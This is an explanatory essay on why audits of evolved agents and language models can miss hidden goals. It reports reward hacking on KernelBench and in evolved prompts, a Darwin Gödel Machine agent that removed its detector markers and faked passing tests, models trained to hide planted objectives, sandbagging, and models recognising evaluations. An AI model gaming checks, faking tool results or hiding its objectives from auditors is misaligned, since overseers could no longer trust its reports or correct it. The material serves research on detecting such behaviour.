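*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the benchmark, KernelBench, ran the correct reference program before the new kernel, so a kernel could pick up the reference's results and return them as its own. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle error in the code.

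The company's researchers later measured how much of the apparent gain came from faulty tasks. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), they ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded tasks with defects, such as outputs that hardly varied or reference programs that did needless work, the average fell to 1.49 times.

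They also published two of the offending kernels. One ran 124 times faster than the reference. Its task included a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. By that step the list contained only one number, so the answer was always 1, and the kernel filled in that constant. A comment in the code gives this reason. The kernel still contains long nested loops that process the input, but nothing uses their result. The compiler presumably removed them, which would explain the speed. A reader who skimmed the loops would think that the kernel did the computation.

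The other kernel ran 51 times faster because it multiplied each row by a single number, while the reference multiplied by a full matrix that was zero everywhere except on its diagonal. Lange and colleagues list this as an exploit too, but any competent programmer would make the same improvement. The speedup is misleading only as a measure of how well the system optimises code that is already efficient.

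### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues found a clearer case of cheating when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own language model. With long inputs, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* adds that the agent later treated a fake log like this as evidence that its changes worked.

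To detect the fault, the researchers had the agent's code put markers in the log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks. It earned up to 1 point for avoiding fake calls and, if it made none, up to 1 more for using tools throughout.

Over 150 rounds, the best honest agent, number 96, scored 1.67. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but without solving the problem. Its code no longer wrote the markers that the detector looked for, even though the instructions forbade changing them. A search that returned only the highest scorer would have returned agent 114.

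The researchers caught the agent by comparing its code with its parent's. The change replaces the markers with a structured record of each tool call, and the comment beside it describes it that way, so it looks like routine tidying. A reader had to know how the detector worked to recognise the change as cheating. The agents could not see the detector's code while modifying themselves in this case. Zhang and colleagues report that agents cheated more often when they could see it.

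### Prompts that describe the exploit

Evolutionary search can also improve a prompt, the instructions given to a language model. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used a method called GEPA, which keeps a pool of prompts. In each round, one model carries out ten tasks using a prompt from the pool. A second model reads the answers and their scores, then writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same ten tasks, GEPA tests it on 50 others and adds it to the pool. GEPA chooses which prompts to revise next from those that did best on at least one of the 50 tasks, which keeps a single early success from dominating the search.

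Biddulph and Carroll deliberately used flawed scoring rules in three settings:

- In a multiple-choice quiz, half the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the rule rewarded that answer.
- In conversations about delusional ideas, the rule rewarded agreement with users who trusted AI, but sensible replies to users who were sceptical.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to criticise its own solution, and the grader could read the criticism, so leaving it out raised the score.

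One evolved quiz prompt told the model to look for a black square beside an answer and choose that answer whatever the question was. Whenever the square marked a wrong answer, the model chose it. It scored 0.89 out of 1 under the flawed scoring rule but 0.39 when Biddulph and Carroll counted correct answers. Another prompt told the model to repeat any answer it had already given, with the explanation that this "guarantees a score of 1.0" even if the answer was wrong.

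For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same model by reinforcement learning, which changes its weights, and examined the reasoning it wrote before answering. A judge model looked for a description of the exploit in each case of cheating. In the word puzzle, among models that cheated equally often, the judge found a description in 93 per cent of cases when it read the prompts and in 1 per cent when it read the reasoning. Two people checked a sample of the judge's decisions and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

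The 93 per cent comes from searches in which the experimenters had told the second model to look for exploits, so it is unsurprising that the prompts described them. Without that instruction, only one search in the word puzzle produced frequent cheating, and its prompts described the exploit in 32 per cent of cases. In the quiz, prompts described the exploit almost as often without the instruction as with it. The quiz is therefore the best evidence that evolved prompts can describe an unintended strategy even when the second model was not told to look for one.

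Evolved prompts accumulate unnecessary text, much as evolved programs do. Biddulph and Carroll had a model divide each prompt into pieces and try removing different combinations. They could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95 per cent of the score, and the shorter prompts described the exploit just as often as the originals.

They also had a model edit the prompts to remove the exploit. In the word puzzle, cheating fell from 47 to 25 per cent when the model was told which trick to look for, but only to 43 per cent when it was given a general definition of cheating. With only the general definition, the model left in instructions not to include criticism, because it hadn't been told that the task required criticism. Like the reader of agent 114's code, it needed information that wasn't in the text.

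This method might help with agents that contain no readable text. In some searches, the second model also received answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and in the word puzzle this raised the prompts' final score by 0.18. An auditor could use the resulting prompt as a written hypothesis about what the trained model had learned, though the hypothesis would still need testing.

### Where reading stops working

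A person can read a prompt of a few hundred words, but not every version of a large program that rewrites itself. Language models can help, though Lange and colleagues found that the models made many mistakes even with specially tuned instructions. On balanced sets of thirty kernels, where guessing would be right half the time, the models identified memory errors with 80 per cent accuracy and numerical errors with 73 per cent. The code may also change after an audit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes an agent, Live-SWE-Agent, that modifies its own tools while it works, so an auditor would have to read the version that ran.

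Some of a program's effects depend on the machine that runs it. Wafer, a company that tests kernels written by language models, describes a kernel that read beyond the memory it was allowed to use. Its output depended on what was stored there, which changed between runs. One version of the system software let the kernel run, while a later version rejects such requests. An auditor could find the overflow by reading the code but could not predict the output from it. Wafer now runs each kernel more than once and rejects it if the outputs differ at all.

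Tests on hidden tasks can also catch exploits that people reading the code miss. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses hidden tasks to evaluate thousands of attempts by three leading models to optimise code. When such a test shows that a score was inflated, someone can read the code to find out how.

Prompts are hard to audit for a different reason, because their effect depends on how a language model responds to them. Some of Biddulph and Carroll's quiz prompts contained a clear instruction to repeat the model's previous answer, but the model often didn't follow it because the user had told it not to rely on that answer. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's instruction, one prompt's average score rose from 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor who read only the prompt would have expected much more cheating than occurred.

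The opposite error is more dangerous. One prompt described the model as a "logic engine" that interacts with a grading script, and this description alone made the model copy the script's answer more often. Another included an instruction to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance", and the model began supporting users' delusions with pseudoscience. In an early version of the word puzzle, a prompt required every link in the chain to be strong and the chain to always have three words. When the model couldn't do both, it used a weak link without saying so. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice such instructions, but most of these examples came from prompts whose plain descriptions of the exploit had already been removed.

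An evolved prompt also need not mention what the model already does. In that early version of the puzzle, the model rarely criticised its own work with any prompt, so the prompts did not need to include an instruction against it. Likewise, the language model chooses every action in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so an auditor could read all of the evolved code and find no trace of an objective that the model already had when the search began.

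## How a goal can stay hidden in evolved structure

An auditor who examines every part of an agent can still miss an objective, for several unrelated reasons, none of which requires the agent to intend to deceive. The clearest cases come from self-copying programs, models of genes and metabolism, a silicon chip and perhaps a malaria parasite. In most of these cases, a behaviour or an ability stayed hidden rather than a goal, but the same mechanisms could hide a goal.

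### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria studied how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. Programs in his system copied themselves faster if they performed certain tasks. Ofria wanted to separate this benefit from robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

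Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the programs the same inputs in every test, while inputs in the main environment varied. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs, so they passed the tests and copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

The deletion rule in Ofria's system is enough to explain why programs evolved to stop during the test. The rule removed mutants that were fast during the test and spared those that were fast only outside it, so it favoured programs that stopped when they received certain inputs. These programs needed no representation of the test or its purpose.

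Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because programs now performed the tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test.

A rough calculation shows why half is a good rate. If a program performs the task on a share q of occasions, it passes one test with probability 1 − q and then enjoys the benefit on a share q of occasions. The average benefit to a new mutant is therefore proportional to

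q(1 − q),

which is largest when q is ½. With k independent tests the expression becomes q(1 − q)ᵏ, which is largest when q is 1/(k + 1). Nine tests would favour programs that performed the task one time in ten, and about 39 per cent of those would pass. This ignores how an advantage compounds once a program has passed, but it suggests that repeating the test would have slowed the improvement without stopping it.

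Ofria succeeded when he dropped the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each lineage and, as the experiment ran, eliminated any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Like Ofria, an auditor who knows what to measure can measure agents in ordinary use. His programs evolved to behave differently under test because the test determined, over many generations, which of them survived, so his experiment doesn't show that evolved agents generally do this. Selection would not have prepared an evolved agent without that history to pass an audit, though the agent might still react oddly to the audit's unusual conditions. Language models can also recognise an evaluation, but for other reasons.

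### Abilities that nobody selected

The lamp robot's imagined corner-seeking circuit would be idle in every scored trial. *Latent phenotypes pervade gene regulatory circuits* (Payne and Wagner, 2014) reports how often a system that does one job can also do others it was not required to do. The model has three genes, each of which is on or off. Each gene has a table of eight entries, which gives its next state for every combination of the three genes' present states. The three tables have 24 entries in total, each 0 or 1, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible circuits, and Payne and Wagner examined all of them.

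From any of its eight starting states, a circuit eventually settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle. Suppose a circuit is required only to stay off if all three genes start off. If it settles into some other pattern from a different start, Payne and Wagner call that pattern a latent phenotype. Among circuits required to stay in a given state, 88 per cent had at least one latent phenotype, compared with 61 per cent of those required to move from one state to another.

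The first figure comes from counting the possible circuits. The requirement that "all off" stays "all off" fixes one entry in each table and leaves 21 free, which allows 2²¹ = 2,097,152 circuits. A circuit has no latent phenotype only if every other start also leads to "all off". Cayley's formula, which counts branching trees, gives 8⁶ = 262,144 such circuits, or one in eight. With N genes the share is 1/2ᴺ, so only one in 1,024 ten-gene circuits would have no latent phenotype. An auditor therefore has more reason to expect behaviour that no trial scored in larger networks.

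The same three genes produce both the required pattern and the latent one, so an auditor looking for a component that was idle in the scored situations might find none.

The latent patterns can also change while the required function stays the same. Payne and Wagner found that, among circuits that share a single function, small mutations can turn any one into any other without losing that function along the way. Circuits required to stay in one given state have 2,372 different latent patterns among them. A lineage could pass through many of these with no change in its score, so auditing one ancestor would reveal little about the latent behaviour of its descendants.

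Wagner found much the same in models of metabolism, the network of chemical reactions a cell uses to build what it needs. In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) started with the reactions of *E. coli* and changed them at random, drawing on more than 5,000 known reactions. They kept only changes that left the network able to make 63 essential substances from glucose. They collected 500 such networks and calculated whether each could also sustain life on any of 49 other carbon sources.

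Of the 500 networks, 96 per cent could live on at least one source besides the required one. On average, a network could live on 4.86 others, and more than a third could live on six or more. The average varied with the required source, from 9.75 for networks required to live on acetate to only 0.1 for those required to live on deoxyadenosine. Different networks gained different abilities. Networks were more likely to have gained the ability to use a source if it was only a few reactions away from the required one, but the association was weak (a correlation of −0.42). Knowing what a network was required to do would therefore give an auditor only a rough idea of what else it could do.

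Payne and Wagner listed every circuit, and Barve and Wagner sampled networks at random, rather than running an evolutionary search for the required function. Their percentages therefore describe what is typical of systems that meet a requirement. A search that penalised connections might find systems with fewer extra abilities, since Barve and Wagner found that networks with more reactions had more of them.

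An extra ability is also much less than a goal, since being able to live on acetate doesn't make an organism seek it. A latent behaviour would count as a hidden goal only if it steered the agent towards some outcome under the right conditions, and most of what a network does in unfamiliar conditions is probably aimless. These studies do undermine one argument an auditor might make, that an agent can't have an ability because nothing in its history would have selected for it.

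### Mechanisms that the diagram leaves out

A circuit diagram may not show everything that matters, so an auditor who traces it can miss something. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes one such case. Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip, a grid of cells where software can set what each cell does and which of its neighbours it takes signals from. He used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid, configured by 1,800 bits.

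The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had no clock or outside components for measuring time, and each cell passed on a signal within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times shorter than the periods of the tones. The search loaded each of fifty candidates onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones, and rewarded a large difference in average output voltage between the two frequencies. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other.

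Thompson then worked out which cells the circuit needed. He first traced every path that could lead to the output and discarded everything else, which left about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program held randomly chosen cells at a constant value and kept each change that did not lower the score. After this step, 32 working cells remained.

The circuit performed worse when some of the cells that the tracing had discarded were held constant, even though no path connected them to the output. In one case, two active wires passed through a cell whose own output led nowhere, and holding that output constant severely degraded performance. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis pointed to slight changes in the timing of signals on adjacent wires, but did not identify the physical effect that let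 the circuit measure the tones.

The automatic search for dispensable cells missed some in one corner that mattered. Holding any one of them constant had an effect too small for the program to detect above the noise, but by the time it had fixed all of them, the damage was obvious. Thompson had to intervene by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch occasional errors. Single lesions can also miss redundant parts, but that happens because other parts take over their work.

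The circuit also depended on conditions that no wiring diagram includes. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb beside the chip, or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. Loading the same configuration into another part of the chip lowered its fitness by about 7 per cent.

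Software can also depend on things outside itself. Lehman and colleagues describe a search that tried to repair faulty programs and scored them by how closely their output matched a set of target files. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores, though they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave full marks to every program when the files were missing. Reading the code of any of the other programs would not have explained its score.

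In another reported case, students at the University of Texas entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far from the other pieces. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The player's network contained no information about its opponents' memory, so an auditor who studied only the network would have seen just a bad opening move.

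Thompson found the unconnected cells by experimenting on the chip instead of the diagram. An auditor can find similar mechanisms by testing and lesioning the agent where it actually works and comparing the results with a simulation built from the diagram. If the results disagree, something is missing from the diagram. Stray coupling between neurons is not a concern when an ordinary computer simulates the network, because the neurons then affect one another only as the equations specify. But the body, the surroundings and the scoring code can still explain part of the agent's behavior.

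### Behaviour that forms during life

A complete diagram may also be accurate only for a moment. In *Evolution of Plastic Neurocontrollers for Situated Agents*, Floreano and Mondada describe evolving a wheeled robot whose genome specified no connection strengths. According to Nolfi and Floreano, the robot had eight proximity sensors and three neurons, one hidden and two for the wheels. Each neuron received signals from all the sensors and from the hidden neuron, for a total of 27 connections.

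The genome had six bits for each connection. One bit made it excitatory or inhibitory, and another determined whether it drove the receiving neuron or only adjusted how strongly that neuron responded. The other four bits set its learning rule and learning rate, each from four options. The rules changed a connection's strength according to the activity of the neurons it joined. At birth, every connection got a small random strength.

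The fitness function rewarded robots for driving fast round a looping corridor while staying clear of obstacles. In fewer than ten cycles of sensing and moving, the best robots learned to move forward without getting stuck. One shuffled back and forth until it had a wall on its right, then followed the wall. Its path was jerky on the first lap and smoother on the second.

The connections never stopped changing, even when the robot's behaviour had become steady. Their changes roughly balanced, with one connection strengthening as another weakened. An auditor who recorded all 27 connection strengths twice might wrongly conclude from the differences that the robot had changed its strategy. Nolfi and Floreano point out that the connections could have stabilised and produced similar behaviour, but this never happened in the robots the experimenters analysed. The fitness function scored only behaviour,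 so it did not reward stable connections.

Nolfi and Floreano describe this robot as learning to navigate, not as acquiring a goal, but the same arrangement could make a robot's objective depend on its early experience. Suppose the genome of a lamp robot contained a rule that strengthened whichever connections were active just before the robot touched food. A robot raised where a lamp hung over the food might come to seek light, while one with the same genome raised where a buzzer marked the food might come to seek the sound. Neither objective would appear in the genome or in the network at birth, and lineage records containing only genomes would not reveal them either.

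Nolfi and Parisi evolved robots in which one genome produced two kinds of behaviour. The robots had to explore an arena to find an invisible target. Some lived in an arena with dark walls and others in one with bright walls. Their sensors detected dark walls from about 1 centimetre away and bright walls from about 6 centimetres, so exploring well required different reactions in each arena. As in Nolfi and Parisi's foraging agents, one part of each robot's network trained the part that controlled movement.

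Learning improved the robots' exploration, and robots did better in the kind of arena where they had learned. Before learning, they did worse than robots evolved without learning, so an auditor who tested them at birth would have underestimated them. When the experimenters replaced the inherited weights in the part that controlled the wheels with random numbers, the robots never became good explorers. Learning destroyed what ability they had when the teaching weights were randomised instead. Nolfi and Floreano conclude that the behaviour cannot be divided between the two parts, since it arises from both of them together with the environment.

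An auditor can deal with much of this by raising many copies of one genome in different arenas, with different random initial connection strengths, and checking whether they all end up pursuing the same goal. Freezing the connections partway through a life would show which behaviours depend on the connections continuing to change. The results will hold for upbringings like those the auditor tried. If the agent keeps learning after release, the auditor will have to repeat the tests.

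### When the audit becomes part of selection

Ofria's test removed only the programs it could detect, so the others remained. Any audit may have the same effect if the search uses the audit's results to choose which agents to copy.

Suppose that 100 agents in a population of 1,000 have a hidden goal. In 80 of them the goal takes a form that the audit detects, and in the other 20 it does not. If the experimenter discards the 80, the share of agents with a hidden goal falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent (20 of 920). But the same audit would catch none of the remaining 20, so a clean result from a second run provides no further reassurance.

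What happens next depends on the scores. If the hidden goal has no effect on fitness, its share will stay near 2 per cent apart from chance. If agents with the goal leave 20 per cent more offspring than the rest, the ratio of agents with the goal to agents without it after n generations is

(20/900) × 1.2ⁿ.

After nine generations one agent in ten has the hidden goal again, and after 21 generations about half do. Mutation may occasionally turn an undetectable form into a detectable one, which the audit will catch. The experimenter could then see a few detections in every generation and believe the audit was working, even though it was missing nearly all the agents with the goal.

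Malaria parasites may similarly have evolved to escape a medical test. Most rapid tests for falciparum malaria in Africa detect a protein called HRP2. These tests can miss parasites that lack the gene for it, and an infected person with a negative result may go untreated. Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, studied 12,572 people with symptoms of malaria. They estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7 per cent of falciparum cases because of the missing gene. The DNA beside the deletion was almost identical across parasites, which suggests that the deletion had spread recently and quickly.

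Feleke and colleagues propose that testing people and treating those who test positive drove this spread. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* reports that parasites with such deletions were circulating in 2009, before the tests were in wide use. The tests therefore did not create the first of these parasites, but they could still have increased the parasites' share. An audit can likewise favour undetectable goals that existed before it.

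The usual reply is that experimenters should keep the audit out of the selection process. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for this with an example about training AI systems. A developer has a list of training ideas, nine in ten of which produce a misaligned system, meaning one with unwanted objectives. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned systems and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones, but every misaligned system that fails is only a small change away from one that passes.

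If the developer penalises failure during training, the training will probably make that small change. Only about 10 per cent of the resulting systems will be aligned, even though they pass. The developer can instead test each system after training, discard it if it fails, and start again with another idea. Out of every 100 systems, nine aligned ones and nine misaligned ones will pass, so a system that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

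In evolutionary search, this would mean auditing only the final agent and, if it failed, restarting from new random genomes. No agent would reproduce after passing an audit, so in every new run the audit would still catch 80 per cent of hidden goals and miss the undetectable 20 per cent. If each run had a 10 per cent chance of producing a hidden goal, an agent that passed would have about a 2 per cent chance of having one, however many runs came before it.

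*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects that holding the test out is not always the better choice. Its argument uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds of alignment after a pass = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds of alignment before the test.

In the developer's example, this is (0.9/0.1) × (1/9) = 1, or even odds. Training on the test usually makes the first fraction smaller, but it may also make aligned systems more common. If it raised their share from 10 to 60 per cent and made the test useless, the developer would do better than with the held-out test. The same essay warns that the attempts are not independent. Repeated failures suggest that all the ideas on the list are poor, which lowers the odds for the next one.

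Keeping an audit out of the selection process is also difficult in practice. An experimenter who keeps adjusting the fitness function until an agent passes is selecting on the audit too, though more slowly than the search would. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* accepts that developers can overfit to a held-out test, but argues from experience that this is a much smaller problem than training on the test directly. The paper's case is weaker if aligned systems are rare and the test is poor. If only 1 per cent of systems are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2 per cent.

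An experimenter might reasonably use some audits to guide the search, because doing so makes good agents more common. But the experimenter should keep at least one audit out of the search, since an audit that has shaped the agents is a poor measure of how they turned out.

### Limits on automatic checking

No program can read code and reliably determine, for every possible controller, whether that controller would ever do a particular thing. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953 and which concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

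No procedure can determine, for every possible controller, whether it will ever drive its robot into a corner. If one existed, we could use it to determine whether any program P ever finishes. We would build a controller that circles in the open while running P one step at a time, and drives into a corner once P finishes. This controller would reach the corner only if P finishes, so checking the controller would also settle the question for P. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

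The theorem doesn't make any particular controller impossible to understand. A checker could give correct answers for many programs and "unknown" for the rest. The Centipede player's code is so simple that an auditor can see that the player cannot respond to the screen. Experimenters can also restrict a search to kinds of programs that are easy to check.

The argument also requires programs with unlimited memory, so it doesn't apply to finite networks. A three-gene circuit has eight states, and anyone can trace what it does from each one. A Markov Brain with sixteen nodes, each on or off, has 65,536 states, and if its gates are deterministic, a computer can list every transition almost instantly.

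However, the time needed to check every possible input rises steeply with the size of the system. If a robot has eight proximity sensors and each returns one of 1,024 values, there are 2⁸⁰ possible sets of readings, or about 10²⁴. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 38 million years, even if the controller had no memory.

Better methods check whole regions of inputs together. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. Once an auditor assumes which neurons are above their thresholds, the network reduces to a linear formula. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ such cases, but verification programs can often rule out many at once. However, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Networks with memory are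 generally even harder to check because the checker must consider long sequences of inputs.

These results describe the worst cases, and a particular evolved controller with a dozen neurons may be easy to verify. The auditor must still state exactly what to check. A verifier might prove that a robot never enters a corner in the dark, but only if the auditor thought to check for that. The proof would also apply only to the network and arena as the auditor described them. For example, a proof based on Thompson's traced diagram would have left out the unconnected cells.

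## Audits tried on models with planted goals

If an auditor examines twenty evolved robots and reports that none has a hidden goal, that may be true, or the auditor's methods may be such that they could not have detected one. Nobody can tell which without knowing the right answer from another source. Researchers who audit language models avoid this problem by planting an objective in a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know the objective. In this exercise, called an auditing game, a red team trains the model and one or more blue teams investigate it.

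### A model that exploits its grader

Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran an auditing game that later games build on. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how they planted the objective.

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human ratings. If the reward model overrates certain answers, the chatbot can learn to exploit the error. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors. In one, reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette.

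The red team trained a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on documents that described the 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. At first, the model's answers readily revealed its goal of getting high scores from reward models. This would have made the audit too easy, so the red team also trained it never to give that reason.

The model also exploited the other five errors, which a model that had learned only 47 separate habits in training would have had no reason to do. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except the claim that reward models score them highly, so the red team could be confident that the model was pursuing high scores. The same reasoning applies to moving the lamp.

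The model showed its odd habits in ordinary conversation, much as the homing robot showed its attraction to light in every trial. The auditors had to find the objective behind those habits.

### How three teams out of four found it

Four blue teams investigated the model with different levels of access. All but one could search a representative sample of its training data. The teams first investigated freely, and then the red team told each of them about one of the 52 habits. The teams had to explain its cause and list the model's other habits with the same cause.

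The three teams with training data gave the correct answer, and the fourth failed. All three found the few documents that described the reward-model errors. They could then read the list of 52 errors or ask the model to recite what it had learned about such errors.

They could reach those documents in several ways. By chatting with the model, they found many quirks, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, but the model's explanations were vague. When asked to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors used **prefilling**, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and having the model continue. When they began the answer as a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

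The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a **sparse autoencoder**, a network that represents a model's internal activity as "features", which are usually easier to interpret than single neurons. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features it activated, and found one that responded to text about reward-model errors.

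Anthropic later found a simpler explanation for this result, which had seemed to reveal something hidden in the network. An ordinary search of the training data for text similar to the same sentence found the documents equally well. The autoencoder did better than the search on a harder test. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the data with the recipe returned only more recipes, but the active features included some about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

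Another technique made the model write both sides of a conversation. The red team had trained it to hide its planted goal when answering as the assistant, but not when writing the user's questions, and some of those questions were directly about that goal.

One model and four teams are too few to rank the techniques, and Anthropic advises against ranking them. But the result shows how much the teams with training data depended on a written description of the objective, which a real model's training data might not contain.

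### Automated auditors

Human auditors can't replay an auditing game because they already know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an auditing agent from a language model and ran it many times on the same game. A single run found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time, and the agent tended to fix on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42 per cent. The developers had used this game while improving the agent, so it may do worse on others.

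Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test much broader in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation, in a language model with 70 billion parameters. They taught each behaviour either with documents describing it or with sample conversations demonstrating it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. Combining these produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

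The auditor was another language model, which questioned each target model and then submitted ten guesses. The scoring was lenient, since an audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated every audit 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools available besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Adjusting the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
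| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn, or continuing raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The helper model wrote many varied inputs for the model being audited and returned all the results. Without this helper, the auditor often neglected a useful tool, and it never used raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The adjustment for honesty made the audits worse because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads.

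Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four points. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features about programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the auditor still failed to guess the behaviour.

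Behaviours that appeared only under specific conditions were sometimes easy to find with the right tool. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When it made the model write the user's turns, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which suggested what to test. The auditor then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained with documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained with conversations.

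The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on models taught by documents and given the weaker training against confession to 22.2 per cent on models taught by conversations and given the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so testing a tool only on the first group would have greatly overstated its effectiveness.

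An automated auditor's results can also depend on incidental details of its instructions, so two audits of the same model could reach opposite conclusions about how often it cheats. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had language models stage coding tasks to see whether other models would cheat, and judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When the auditor could consult an unrelated piece of software for inspiration, the average score in one pairing of auditor and suspect fell from 4.8 to 1.3. In another pairing, giving the auditor records of the suspect's earlier behaviour raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1, but a short summary of the benchmark those records came from produced most of that increase.

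All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so auditors were not penalized for suspecting every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both models trained to underperform on tests and models that were not. Its blue team classified only one of five models correctly, or two of five once it could train the models itself. The team's first report wrongly identified all three of the normal models as sandbagging.

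### Comparing a suspect with other models

An auditor can also look for whatever makes a suspect unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one shared dictionary of features on four language models, which they call the reference panel. When a fifth model arrives, the dictionary stays fixed, and the auditor fits only a linear map D that predicts the new model's activity h from the panel's features z. What the map fails to predict is the residual

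r = h − Dz.

A second dictionary, trained on r alone, lists features that the panel doesn't account for.

To test this, Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's theory that planets move on small circles called epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The planted mechanism ranked first among the residual features in all six paired runs, three for each model. Intervening on these features while the models ran reduced the planted talk to zero for every objective in both models. On one model, Wu and Che also tried a dictionary trained on the suspect alone and another trained on a pair of models, but neither ranked the planted mechanism first.

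These results are impressive, but the planted objectives were easy to find. Each was a conspicuous topic, added to a finished model through a small set of extra weights, and no panel model had been given it. If every model on the panel shared an unwanted objective, the features for that objective would probably be in the shared dictionary and not in the residual. Similarly, if every run of the search in the lamp arena produced light-seekers, no robot would stand out. Evolved controllers may also have too little in common for a panel to be useful. For example, C1 and C2 evolved for the same task at Sussex but used light in opposite ways.

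### Models that suspect a test

By late 2026, auditors of the most capable language models faced a problem that planted goals don't reproduce well. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call **evaluation awareness**, and may behave differently as a result. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96 per cent of test cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

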